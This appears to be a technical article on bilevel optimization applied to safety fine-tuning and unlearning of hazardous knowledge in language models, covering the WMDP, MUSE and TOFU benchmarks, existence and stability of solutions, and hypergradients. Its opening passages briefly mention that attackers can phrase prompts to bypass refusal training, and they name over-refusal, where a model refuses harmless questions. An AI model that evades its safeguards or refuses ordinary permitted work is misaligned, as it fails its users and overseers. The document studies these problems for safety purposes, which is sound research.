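# Bilevel optimization and safety fine-tuning that must preserve capabilities

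## Bilevel problems and safety fine-tuning

A bilevel optimization problem is an optimization problem whose allowed points are the solutions of a second optimization problem. Economists introduced the idea in the 1930s to describe markets in which one firm moves before another. Machine-learning researchers now also apply it to safety fine-tuning, the further training that makes a language model less dangerous. Such training usually has two goals, for instance forgetting hazardous knowledge and staying useful for everything else, and developers may not care about them equally. In a bilevel problem, the solution is whichever option best serves the less important goal among those that meet the more important one as fully as possible. Whether such a problem has a definite answer depends on details that are easy to miss in the formula.

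A model trained on enough virology can help someone build a biological weapon. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *The WMDP Benchmark* that attackers can word their prompts to bypass this training, and the model still has the knowledge. They want developers to also use unlearning, which changes the model to remove the knowledge itself, so that attackers can't get it even if they bypass the refusal.

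Their experiments also indicate how much unlearning harms other capabilities. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, answered 65.5% of their biosecurity questions correctly. After they applied CUT, their own unlearning method, it answered 29.3% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Older methods did much worse. SSD, for example, lowered the biosecurity score only to 55.2% but reduced the MMLU score to 41.5%. Even CUT removed much of the introductory virology and computer security knowledge that the team had wanted to keep.

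Refusal training has the same difficulty. A model can reach a perfect refusal rate on dangerous requests by refusing everything. In milder forms of this failure, known as over-refusal, it refuses some harmless questions.

### Losses, data and the retrained model

A language model computes its output using a long list of numbers called weights, written θ. A loss is a function of θ that measures how badly the model does on some data. The usual loss for text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. A token with probability 1 contributes nothing, one with probability 1/2 contributes about 0.69, and a token's contribution grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. The gradient of a loss L, written ∇L(θ), points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes many small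 steps in the opposite direction, each replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. Fine-tuning continues this process after a model's main training, usually with far less data.

Unlearning requires two datasets. The forget set contains the material whose influence should be removed, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. Researchers use these to define a forget loss f(θ), which falls as the model forgets, and a retain loss r(θ), which is low when the model still performs well. The retain loss is often the ordinary text loss. Forget losses require more design, though the simplest is the ordinary loss with its sign flipped.

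Both losses only approximate what the developer wants, and the choice of data can matter as much as the mathematics. Li and colleagues drew their forget sets from biology papers and GitHub. For the retain set they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because CUT worked better when the retain set differed from the forget set. They link the loss of virology knowledge to that choice, since general Wikipedia text does little to specify which biology knowledge to preserve.

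When someone wants data deleted, a natural standard of success is the model a developer would get by retraining from scratch without that data (the forget set). In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this retraining exact unlearning. It is too expensive to do routinely, so they use the retrained model for comparison and ask that an unlearned model score about the same on any measure and any text.

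By this standard, a model can forget too much. A membership inference attack uses a model's loss on a passage to guess whether the passage was in the training data. An unusually low loss indicates that it was, but so does an unusually high loss after clumsy unlearning. A formulation that minimizes the forget loss may therefore fail to match the retrained model, and vice versa. The standard also does not determine a single set of weights. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, observe that retraining twice from different random seeds can give two models with different probabilities on the forget set, although neither has seen it.

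Comparison with a retrained model is harder to use as a standard when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues aim to remove a whole field of knowledge using limited samples of it, and they judge success by test accuracy instead.

Most of the relevant evidence on unlearning comes from three benchmarks. TOFU contains twenty question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for language models. A model learns all the pairs and then has to forget those about 2, 10 or 20 authors. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test comparing this model with one fine-tuned only on the retain set, so a high value means the test did not detect a difference between them. Its "model utility" combines scores on the remaining authors, real authors and facts about the world.

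MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It has six criteria. After unlearning, the model should not reproduce the forget set, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The model should also stay useful, and unlearning should still work when the forget set is large or when requests come one after another. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods and found that only one avoided severe privacy leakage and that the methods often damaged general ability.

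The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They test knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, and a good method lowers accuracy on them while keeping MMLU accuracy unchanged. Researchers still use WMDP this way, with Wikitext as the retain set, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

### Three ways to combine two losses

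According to Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, almost all earlier work on unlearning in language models adds the two losses with a fixed weight λ:

minimize f(θ) + λ r(θ)

CUT does this too. The weight λ sets the trade-off between the two losses, so a change that lowers the retain loss by one unit is worth making if it raises the forget loss by less than λ. A developer who wants to prioritize forgetting can make λ small, but has to find how small by trial and error.

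Another way is to set a limit on one loss and minimize the other. Write m for the lowest value that the forget loss can take. Then the problem is

minimize r(θ) subject to f(θ) ≤ m + ε

where the tolerance ε is the amount by which the forget loss may exceed its minimum. Within the limit, further forgetting earns nothing. Beyond it, no gain in usefulness counts.

The bilevel problem allows no excess at all:

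minimize r(θ) subject to θ ∈ argmin f

Here argmin f is the set of all θ that minimize f. The lower level minimizes f, and the upper level minimizes r over argmin f. One can also write the lower level as the value-function constraint f(θ) ≤ m, which makes the bilevel problem a tolerance problem with ε = 0.

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue for this ranking from cases such as privacy law, where a developer who doesn't remove the data has failed, whatever else the model can do. Forgetting therefore comes first, and the model's remaining capacity goes to usefulness. The mathematics also works in the opposite order. If f and r are swapped, the formula describes a developer who makes the model forget only as much as it can without becoming less useful.

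They compare the formulations on an example with a single number θ in place of a model's weights. The forget loss is |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, which equals 2 everywhere from −1 to 1 and rises outside that interval. The retain loss is (θ − 2)², which is lowest at θ = 2. The bilevel solution is θ = 1, the point of the interval nearest to 2. A tolerance ε of up to 2 on the forget loss moves the solution to 1 + ε/2. The weighted sum gives θ = 2 − 1/λ if λ is above 1, and the bilevel solution θ = 1 for every positive λ up to 1.

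*BLUR* says that any value in the interval is optimal in the limit where forgetting dominates, but that is true only at λ = 0, when the retain loss drops out. The example therefore separates the two formulations less than intended. Some positive λ does give the bilevel solution exactly here, but this depends on the forget loss having a corner at θ = 1. A smooth forget loss has zero gradient at its minimizers, so generally no positive λ would give the bilevel solution exactly.

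A more robust difference is that the bilevel problem does not depend on the scale of the forget loss. Doubling that loss leaves argmin f unchanged, but it makes the weighted sum favour forgetting more, so λ needs retuning. The drawback of the bilevel problem is that a model whose forget loss is a millionth above the minimum is as inadmissible as the original model, even if it is much more useful than any admissible one.

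### General and simple bilevel problems

Bilevel problems come from the theory of games with a leader and a follower. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Nolasco, King and Vassiliadis, 2025) traces them to the economist von Stackelberg in 1934, and to Bracken and McGill, who brought them into operations research in 1973 as optimization problems with another optimization problem among their constraints. *A Review on Bilevel Optimization* (Sinha, Malo and Deb, 2017) gives the classic case of two firms. The leading firm chooses its output first, and its rival sees this choice and picks its own most profitable output. The leader can work out the rival's response beforehand, so it chooses with that response in mind.

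In symbols, the leader chooses x and the follower answers with y:

minimize F(x, y) over x, where y ∈ argmin g(x, ·)

The notation argmin g(x, ·) means the set of all y that minimize g(x, y) for the given x. A similar problem arises in machine learning when a developer decides how heavily to weight each training example. Here x is the set of weights, y is the model trained with them, g is the training loss, and F is the loss on separate validation data.

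The follower may have several equally good replies to the same x. If F(x, y) differs among them, the leader's choice has no definite value. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, put the "min" in their formula in quotation marks for this reason, and Nolasco and colleagues call the problem "not well-posed" in such cases. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) raises the same point about reweighting language-model training data, where the score of a weighting depends on which model is chosen if many models minimize the training loss.

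A complete definition must specify whether the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour (the optimistic formulation) or against it (the pessimistic one). Much of the literature avoids this choice by assuming that each x has a unique reply y(x). The problem then reduces to the single-level problem of minimizing F(x, y(x)) over x, as *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) explains.

The unlearning problem has no follower, because both levels share one variable, the model's weights. In *Simple Bilevel Programming and Extensions Part-I*, Dempe, Dinh and colleagues (2019) call a problem of this form simple because it has one decision variable instead of the original form's two. A simple bilevel problem can still be hard to solve, but it is convex if both losses are convex (bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global one). The general problem need not be convex even then.

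The simple form needs a lower level with multiple solutions. The upper level affects the answer only if many sets of weights forget equally well and some of them are more useful than others. If the forget loss had a single minimizer, the constraint would admit exactly one model, and the developer could replace the retain loss with any other function without changing the answer.

Samadi, Burbano and Yousefian (2025), in *On iteratively regularized first-order methods for simple bilevel optimization*, connect the simple form with "optimal solution selection". They list training over-parameterized models, which have more parameters than their data can determine, as one of its uses. *Conditional Gradient Methods with Standard LMO for Stochastic Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives an example from regression, where the goal is to find the coefficients with the lowest validation loss among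 all coefficients of bounded size that fit the training data as well as possible.

Assuming a unique lower-level solution resolves the difficulty in the general form, but it makes the simple form trivial because the upper-level objective no longer affects the solution. A convergence theorem that requires this assumption therefore covers only unlearning problems in which the retain loss makes no difference.

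### Well-posedness and the four questions

A problem is well-posed if it has a solution, if its statement determines which solution to choose when there are several, and if small changes in the data change that solution only slightly. For fine-tuning, we would also like an algorithm that finds the solution, so there are four conditions to check in any bilevel formulation.

A minimizer can fail to exist at either level. The sign-flipped text loss has no lower bound, because it keeps falling as the probability of the forget set goes to zero. It therefore has no minimizers, which leaves no candidates for the upper level. A loss may also approach a lower bound without reaching it, as e^(−θ) does when θ grows. In the upper level, the retain loss can keep falling along an unbounded set of lower-level minimizers. Mathematicians usually rule out these failures by restricting the variables to a closed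 and bounded region on which the losses are continuous, but fine-tuning seldom puts such explicit limits on a model's weights.

The upper level is meant to select among models that forget equally well, but the retain loss may not single one out. If two of these models also tie on the retain loss, both satisfy the formula, and the starting point and training procedure determine which one the developer gets. This is harmless if the two models behave alike, but less so if they differ in something neither loss measures, such as knowledge of computer security when the retain set is Wikitext.

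Even in one dimension, a small tolerance in the lower-level problem can change the solution sharply. Dempe, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A simple algorithm for the simple bilevel programming (SBP) problem*, let x range from −2 to 2 and take (x − 1)² as the upper-level loss. Their lower-level loss is 0 for x ≤ 0 and δx² for x > 0, where δ is a small positive number. The lower-level minimizers are the points from −2 to 0, so the solution is x = 0. If points with lower-level loss up to ε are also allowed, where ε ≥ δ, the solution jumps to x = 1, which has a lower-level loss of only δ and an upper-level loss of 0. This can happen for any positive tolerance ε, however small, if δ is no larger than ε.

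A small change in the loss also moves the solution to 1. Setting δ to zero changes the lower-level loss by at most 4δ anywhere on the interval, but it makes every point a minimizer.

For a fixed problem, Dempe and colleagues prove that as the tolerance shrinks to zero, any point the solutions converge to solves the original bilevel problem. But how small the tolerance has to be depends on how flat the lower-level loss is just outside its set of minimizers. Fine-tuning always involves some tolerance, because numerical methods almost never minimize a loss exactly. For a large model, nobody has a ready way to tell whether that tolerance is small enough.

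The general form can behave worse. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) proves that, even when the losses at both levels are perfectly smooth, the best upper-level value available at each x can be almost any function of x, including one with jumps. This typically can't happen when the lower level is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction by at least a fixed amount. But a strongly convex lower level has only one minimizer, so this remedy doesn't help with a simple bilevel problem.

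Sinha and colleagues report that bilevel problems in their general form are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time. Even checking that a proposed solution is optimal is NP-hard. For convex simple bilevel problems, some algorithms have proven convergence rates, including the one in *An Accelerated Gradient Method for Convex Smooth Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2024), although they have no explicit description of the set of lower-level minimizers they must search.

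The definition requires a point in argmin f, which contains only global minimizers. Gradient methods do not generally find these when the loss is not convex, as is the case for language models. Nolasco and colleagues warn that admitting local minimizers or stationary points (points where the gradient is zero) generally changes the problem being solved. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) argues that algorithms that accept any stationary point in the lower level can get stuck at saddle points, which are not local minima.

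*Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2026) names language-model unlearning as a prominent application. It found no earlier method that guaranteed approximate stationarity at both levels, with a bound on the number of samples, when both losses are nonconvex and can only be estimated from random samples. It proposes two algorithms to provide this guarantee. Stationarity is still a weak guarantee for forgetting, because a model that has forgotten nothing can already be a stationary point of the forget loss. If the model fits the forget set perfectly, the gradient of the ordinary text loss on that set is zero, and it stays zero when the loss is negated to form the forget loss.

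## When the lower level has several solutions

When the upper level reweights training data and the lower level trains a model on it, the lower level normally has several solutions, because large models usually have many sets of weights with equally low training loss.

Lucchetti and colleagues published a small example in 1987 that shows how much can depend on such ties. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, use it in this form:

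minimize x² + y² over x, where y minimizes xy over 0 ≤ y ≤ 1

To minimize xy, the follower picks y = 0 when x is positive and y = 1 when x is negative. When x = 0, xy is zero for every y, so every y from 0 to 1 is optimal and the problem does not determine which one the follower picks.

The leader's loss is therefore x² for positive x and x² + 1 for negative x, while at x = 0 it could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the optimistic formulation, the follower picks y = 0 at the tie. The loss there is then 0, the lowest possible value, so x = 0 is the solution. Under the pessimistic formulation, the follower picks y = 1, so the loss at x = 0 is 1. Small positive values of x do much better, with a loss of 0.01 at x = 0.1 and 0.0001 at x = 0.01. The loss can get arbitrarily close to 0, but no x makes it exactly 0, so the pessimistic problem has no solution.

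A leader who settles for x = 0.0001 loses very little. But successively better choices of x converge to 0, which is a bad choice. If a computer rounds a tiny positive x to zero, the pessimistic loss rises from almost 0 to 1. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, gets the same result without squares in the upper level, using |x| + y as the leader's loss and −xy as the follower's.

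### When a solution exists

As before, F(x, y) is the leader's loss and g(x, y) is the follower's. The optimistic leader minimizes φₒ(x), the lowest value of F among the follower's optimal replies to x. The pessimistic leader minimizes φₚ(x), the highest value of F among those replies.

A function is lower semicontinuous if its value at a point never exceeds the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. It may jump down at a point but not up. By Weierstrass's theorem, such a function has a minimum on any closed and bounded set.

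The optimistic problem has a solution if F and g are continuous, x and y range over closed and bounded sets, and the follower's options do not depend on x. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* proves the main step, that φₒ is lower semicontinuous, as follows. Take a sequence of choices xₖ that converges to x, and let yₖ be the follower's optimal reply to xₖ that is best for the leader. Because the replies stay in a closed and bounded set, some subsequence converges to a reply y. Each yₖ is at least as good for the follower at xₖ as any alternative, so by continuity the same is true of y at x. This makes y an optimal reply to x, so the leader can do at least as well at x as in the limit of the sequence.

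Parra and Salas (2026), in *Applicability of the MPCC approach to Zeng reformulations of nonlinear pessimistic bilevel programming*, note that the pessimistic problem can lack a solution even when all the data are continuous, the sets are bounded and the follower's problem is convex. A solution exists if φₚ is also lower semicontinuous. The usual way to ensure this is to require that every optimal reply to x be a limit of optimal replies to nearby choices, however those choices approach x. The Lucchetti example fails this requirement because y = 1 is an optimal reply to x = 0, but the optimal replies to positive x are all 0.

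By continuity, a limit of optimal replies is itself optimal, but extra optimal replies can also appear at the limit. These can only lower the minimum that defines φₒ, so φₒ remains lower semicontinuous. But they can raise the maximum that defines φₚ, which makes φₚ jump up at the limit.

Even the optimistic formulation has two versions, which authors often treat as the same. The leader can minimize φₒ over x, or minimize F over all pairs of x and an optimal reply y. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) show that these can differ, using an example with a discontinuous lower-level loss. The leader's loss is x − y for x between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the optimal replies are all y from 0 up to but not including 1, and for positive x the only optimal reply is 1. The minimum of φₒ is −1, at x = 0, but no optimal reply gives the leader that loss, so the second version has no solution. Under the conditions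 of the existence theorem, the two versions have the same global solutions, though their local solutions can still differ.

### Repairing the pessimistic problem

One fix is for the leader to guard against the follower's nearly optimal replies as well as its optimal ones. *A Pessimistic Bilevel Stochastic Problem for Elastic Shape Optimization* (2021) proves, for a problem in engineering design, that the pessimistic loss becomes lower semicontinuous if the leader allows for every reply within η of the follower's optimum, for any positive η.

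The same idea works in the Lucchetti example. For x above η, the follower may pick any y up to η/x, so the worst loss is x² + η²/x². The worst loss is smallest at x = √η, where it equals 2η. With η = 0.0001, the leader chooses x = 0.01 and loses at most 0.0002. The tolerance gives the problem a solution by keeping the leader away from the tie at x = 0, but the solution approaches that point as η shrinks to zero.

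Bergounioux and Haddou (2018), in *A regularization method for ill-posed bilevel optimization problems*, change the follower's loss instead. Their leader maximizes a positive payoff, and they add a small multiple of the squared payoff to the follower's loss. The follower then prefers the reply worst for the leader among equally good replies. Under convexity assumptions, this modified problem has a solution. As the multiple shrinks, the solutions converge to a pessimistic solution, provided that the gradient of the follower's original loss stays away from zero at the relevant points. The Lucchetti example fails this condition because the gradient is x, which is zero at the tie.

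Parra and Salas study a method by Zeng that turns the pessimistic problem into an optimistic one, so that existing software can solve it. The leader chooses x and also a reference reply ŷ. An adversary then picks the worst y for the leader among all replies with g(x, y) ≤ g(x, ŷ). A ŷ that is suboptimal for the follower only gives the adversary more options, so the leader does best to choose an optimal ŷ. The adversary's options are then exactly the follower's optimal replies.

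The usual next step is to replace the adversary's problem with equations for its multipliers, the weights on the constraints' gradients that balance the objective's gradient. Parra and Salas show that suitable multipliers may not exist. In their example, the adversary has only one option left. The gradients of the active constraints there are vertical and the objective's is horizontal, so no weights can balance them. Adding a small tolerance to the adversary's constraint restores the multipliers. The relaxed problem may have no solution, but if φₚ is lower semicontinuous, its nearly optimal points lead to a pessimistic solution as the tolerances go to zero.

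Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, avoid both the follower's minimum value and the products of multipliers and constraints that make such reformulations hard to solve. If the follower's problem is linear and the leader's loss is quadratic and concave in y, their reformulation is a quadratic problem with linear constraints. Based on promising early experiments, they suggest that pessimistic problems need not be harder than optimistic ones. However, the standard second-order test for confirming a local minimum fails at every candidate solution. The method also requires the follower's problem to be convex, so it doesn't apply when that problem is training a neural network.

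Optimistic problems have solutions more often than pessimistic ones, but these can be unstable. Royset (2026), in *On Stability in Optimistic Bilevel Optimization*, gives an example in which the leader minimizes x + y with x between −1 and 1, and the follower's constraint y² ≤ 0 forces y = 0, so the optimal value is −1. If an error of 1/ν > 0, however small, changes the constraint to y² + 1/ν ≤ 0, no y satisfies it and the problem has no solution.

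To fix this, Royset allows the follower's constraint to be violated by some amount and penalizes the leader by σ times that amount. The optimal value in the example becomes −1 − 1/(4σ) + σ/ν. With σ = 100 and ν = 1,000,000 this is −1.0024, and it converges to −1 if σ grows without bound but more slowly than ν. The general method needs neither convexity nor smoothness, but it compares the follower's reply with every alternative, which for a neural network means every possible setting of its weights. An algorithm can add these comparisons gradually, though it is hard to see how it would cover enough of them for a large model.

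### The hypergradient

The hypergradient is the gradient of φ, the leader's loss as a function of x alone. Gradient-based training requires it because it measures how the leader's loss changes with x, including the change that comes through the follower's reply.

Suppose that g is strongly convex in y and that the follower has no constraints. Then each x has a single optimal reply y*(x), and the gradient of g with respect to y is zero there. Write H for the Hessian of g in y, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how g curves in each direction. Write J for the matrix of mixed second derivatives, once in x and once in y. Since the gradient of g must remain zero as x changes, differentiating it gives

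Jᵀ + H (dy*/dx) = 0, so dy*/dx = −H⁻¹ Jᵀ

The chain rule then gives the formula in Li (2024), in *Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization*:

∇φ(x) = p − J H⁻¹ q

Here p and q are the gradients of F with respect to x and y, and everything is evaluated at y*(x). The first term is the direct effect of x on the leader's loss, and the second is its effect through the follower's reply.

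The formula uses H⁻¹, which doesn't exist if g has no curvature in some direction. In the Lucchetti example, the second derivative of xy in y is zero everywhere. Adding (a/2)y² to the follower's loss, for a small positive a, makes the curvature a. The follower's reply then falls linearly from 1 at x = −a to 0 at x = 0, and between those points the hypergradient is 2x − 2y/a. With a = 0.01 and x = −0.005, the reply is 0.5 and the hypergradient is about −100. As a shrinks, the reply falls more steeply, and at a = 0 it jumps from 1 to 0 and the formula divides by zero.

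Neural networks have singular Hessians because different weights can produce the same output. Consider a network with two weights u and v whose output is uv, and train it to match a target x with the loss (uv − x)². Every pair with uv = x fits perfectly. The loss is constant along this curve of solutions, so at each solution H has no curvature in the direction of the curve. Li notes that under some conditions on the set of stationary points one can use a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the flat directions. This is itself a tie-breaking rule, in which the weights move only as far as they must to stay on the curve as x changes.

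Another common remedy is to add a small penalty on the size of y. When the follower's problem is linear, Nolasco and colleagues add ‖y‖² with a coefficient such as 0.000001, which makes the reply unique so that the rest of their method applies. But Li proves that for some problems any such penalty, however small, completely changes the leader's problem. A simple example is to let g be zero everywhere and F be y² − 2xy. The optimistic reply is y = x, which gives the leader a loss of −x². With any positive penalty on y², the follower picks y = 0, and the leader's loss is 0 for every x.

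### How hard the general problem can be

The optimistic problem in the Lucchetti example has a solution that gradient methods can miss. The slope of φₒ is 2x on either side of zero, and φₒ jumps at zero, so it has no stationary point. Gradient descent with small steps from a negative x approaches zero from the left. The gradient shrinks as it would near a minimum, but the loss converges to 1 instead of the minimum value, 0. Chen and colleagues trace the jump to how the follower's set of optimal replies changes with x. If that set is closed and bounded for each x, φₒ is continuous for every continuous F exactly when the set varies continuously with x. A convex lower level does not guarantee that the set varies continuously.

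Such jumps can also occur when the losses are smooth. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* shows that any lower semicontinuous function with a closed domain is the optimistic loss of some bilevel problem with infinitely differentiable losses. For a function h with finite values, a short construction works. The points on or above the graph of h form a closed set, so by a theorem of Whitney there is a smooth function g(x, t) that is zero on this set and positive everywhere else. If the follower chooses t to minimize g and the leader's loss is t, then the optimal replies to x are all t ≥ h(x), and the optimistic leader gets the smallest of them, h(x).

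Making the lower level convex barely helps. Even if the losses are polynomial and the lower-level problem is convex over a bounded box, φₒ can still be any lower semicontinuous piecewise polynomial function, with any number of jumps.

*Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* also proves that bilevel problems are at least as hard as every problem in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, even if both losses are polynomials of degree at most five and the replies lie in a bounded box. This class is one level above NP. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether some object passes a quick check, while in Σ₂ᵖ the object must pass against every possible reply. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a given range contains a number that no selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to. The leader proposes a number and the follower searches for a selection that adds up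 to it, so confirming the leader's number means ruling out every selection.

These are worst-case results, so a particular fine-tuning problem may be far easier. But they rule out an efficient general method that relies on smoothness alone, unless widely held beliefs about computational complexity are wrong.

Chen and colleagues also show that a unique reply does not guarantee that a gradient method will find the leader's best choice. In their second example, the follower has a strictly convex loss with a single minimizer, so the hypergradient exists. The reply y is a long chain of numbers that all start at zero. The follower's loss pulls the first number towards a small positive target and each other number towards its neighbours, so each gradient step can move at most one more number away from zero. The leader's loss depends only on the second half of the chain. Until nonzero values reach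 that half, the loss has zero gradient in x and the leader stays at x = 0, although the best choice is x = −1.

This result covers many existing algorithms, but each example needs a chain too long for the given number of steps, so more steps would eventually solve it. Li proves a similar result for simple bilevel problems. For any number of steps, there are convex losses for which a gradient method starts within distance 1 of the solution but ends with an upper-level loss that differs from the correct value by at least 1/4.

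### Conditions that make the problem tractable

In all these examples, the lower-level objective is too flat somewhere. Three conditions limit the flatness, and each must hold with the same constant for every x.

Strong convexity is the most demanding. It gives a unique reply and an invertible Hessian, and gradient methods find the reply quickly.

Gradient dominance, also known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, allows many minimizers and does not need convexity. It requires a positive constant μ such that

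‖∇g‖² ≥ 2μ (g − min g)

at every y, where the gradient and the minimum are over y. The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimizer. If a small multiple of F added to g preserves the condition, an algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse reaches a hypergradient of size at most ε in roughly 1/ε² gradient evaluations. Ordinary gradient descent on a single nonconvex loss needs about as many. With noisy gradients at both levels the bound rises to about 1/ε⁶.

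The third condition is a weak sharp minimum, which means g rises at least in proportion to the distance from its minimizers. The forget loss |θ − 1| + |θ + 1| from the earlier example has this property. The loss xy in the Lucchetti example does not, because it rises at the rate |x|, which approaches zero as x does.

Li proves that when the lower level is convex, either of the last two conditions keeps φₒ from jumping, though φₒ can still have kinks. For example, both conditions hold when g is zero, y lies between −1 and 1, and F is xy. The optimistic loss is then −|x| and the pessimistic loss is |x|, so neither has a gradient at x = 0.

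Strong convexity is implausible for neural networks, as the network with two weights shows. A weak sharp minimum is also implausible if the loss is smooth and the weights are unconstrained, because near a minimizer such a loss rises only with the square of the distance.

Gradient dominance is the best candidate, and Chen and colleagues cite several works that use it to prove that neural network training converges, mostly for linear or very wide networks. In the network with two weights, the squared gradient is 4(u² + v²) times the loss, so the condition holds wherever u² + v² stays above some positive number. It fails at u = v = 0, where the gradient is zero although the network does not fit the target. It is therefore realistic to hope that the condition holds near good solutions, but not everywhere.

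The usual text loss is also a problem because it can approach zero without reaching it, as e^(−θ) does. The squared gradient of e^(−θ) shrinks much faster than the function itself, so no fixed μ satisfies gradient dominance. The negated text loss is worse because it has a stationary point at a model that has forgotten nothing. That point isn't a minimum, so it violates gradient dominance.

Local versions of these conditions are also stronger than they look. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems*, describe several recent methods that need good behaviour only near local minimizers, but still need it at every x. One of these, by Masiha and others, smooths the pessimistic loss. Jiang and colleagues consider a lower-level loss that equals y⁴ − 2y² at x = 0 and y² at x = 1. The number of stationary points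 falls from three to one, so at some x in between, stationary points must merge or vanish, and there the second derivative is zero. If the loss changes linearly with x, this happens at x = 2/3, where two minimizers meet at y = 0 and their rate of change becomes infinite. No sufficiently small change to the loss removes such points, although they typically make up a negligible fraction of all x.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that it is unrealistic to assume that the follower always finds a global minimizer. They instead model the follower as a fixed algorithm with a given starting point and step size, and the leader's loss depends on the algorithm's output. This loss can jump when a small change in x sends the algorithm to a different minimum, so they average it over small random changes in x before computing gradients. This formulation is closer to fine-tuning, where a training run produces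 the model. The best x can also depend on the starting point and step size.

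## Minimizing one loss over the minimizers of another

When both levels share the same weights, ties in the lower level do no harm, because breaking them is the upper level's job. The trouble comes instead from the constraint that keeps the weights among the lower-level minimizers. It already appears in a problem with a single number θ:

minimize θ subject to θ ∈ argmin θ²

The only minimizer of θ² is 0, so the solution is 0. This makes the upper level redundant here, but adding a second variable that affects only the upper level would not fix the problem.

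Write F for the upper-level loss, g for the lower-level loss and m for the minimum of g. The standard test for a constrained solution looks for a multiplier λ ≥ 0 that balances the two gradients:

∇F(θ) + λ∇g(θ) = 0

In the example, ∇F is 1 and ∇g is 2θ. At θ = 0, the left-hand side equals 1 for every λ, so the true solution fails the test.

The weighted sum θ + λθ² has the same problem. A larger λ gives the lower-level loss, θ², more priority, but the minimum is at θ = −1/(2λ), which is −0.05 for λ = 10 and −0.0005 for λ = 1,000. The minimum approaches 0 as λ grows but does not reach it for any finite λ.

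Theorems that guarantee a multiplier usually assume Slater's condition, which requires some point to satisfy the constraint strictly. No point satisfies the value-function constraint g(θ) ≤ m strictly, because m is the minimum of g. Slater's condition therefore fails in every simple bilevel problem, as *Convergence, Duality and Well-Posedness in Convex Bilevel Optimization* (Giang-Tran, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Duality theory for optimistic bilevel optimization* (En-Naciri, Lafhim and Zemkoho, 2022) finds the same failure in the general form.

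One can work around the missing multiplier by testing a sequence of points instead of a single point. In the example, the points θ = −1/(2λ) satisfy the balance equation exactly and converge to the solution as λ goes to infinity. Dempe and colleagues derive sequential optimality conditions of this kind for simple bilevel problems, without requiring anything like Slater's condition, and base a schematic algorithm on them.

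### The price of a tolerance

Relaxing the constraint to θ² ≤ ε, for a small tolerance ε, fixes this. Slater's condition then holds because θ = 0 satisfies the constraint strictly. The solution is θ = −√ε, with multiplier 1/(2√ε).

With ε = 0.0001, the solution is −0.01 and the multiplier is 50. With ε = 0.000001, they are −0.001 and 500. So a tolerance of one millionth in the lower level changes the upper-level loss by one thousandth, which is a thousand times as much. A multiplier measures how fast the best upper-level value improves as the constraint loosens. *Variational properties of value functions* (2012) develops this link for convex problems. In the example, that rate is infinite at ε = 0, so no finite multiplier exists there.

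Wang, Shi and Jiang (2024) warn in *Near-Optimal Convex Simple Bilevel Optimization with a Bisection Method* that the multiplier may go to infinity as the tolerance shrinks, which slows convergence and makes the computation numerically unstable. A developer choosing a tolerance must therefore trade accuracy against stability. The budget in BLADE, an unlearning method that prioritizes usefulness, is a tolerance of this kind.

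### When the weighted sum is exact

If |θ| replaces θ², the weighted sum becomes θ + λ|θ|, which rises at rate λ + 1 as θ moves right from zero and at rate λ − 1 as θ moves left. When λ > 1, the minimum is therefore at exactly θ = 0. When λ = 1, every θ ≤ 0 is a minimizer, and when λ < 1 there is no minimum.

Friedlander and Tseng proved that, for convex problems, the weighted sum gives true bilevel solutions for all sufficiently large λ if and only if the bilevel problem has a multiplier, as restated in *Column Partition based Distributed Algorithms for Coupled Convex Sparse Optimization* (2020). A multiplier always exists when the lower level is a linear program. Even then, *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (2025) notes that one can't determine how large λ must be without first solving that linear program.

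Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds*, give a sufficient weight in terms of how sharply g rises. They assume that for some ρ > 0 and α ≥ 1,

(distance from θ to argmin g)^α ≤ ρ (g(θ) − m)

at every θ. The case α = 1 is the weak sharp minimum from the previous section, and |θ| satisfies it with ρ = 1. Let l be the largest size of the gradient of F on argmin g. Then the weighted sum is exact for every λ above ρl, which is 1 in the example. The formula can ask for more than necessary. For the forget loss |θ − 1| + |θ + 1| and retain loss (θ − 2)² from *BLUR*, it gives 3, although a weight of 1 on the forget loss is enough.

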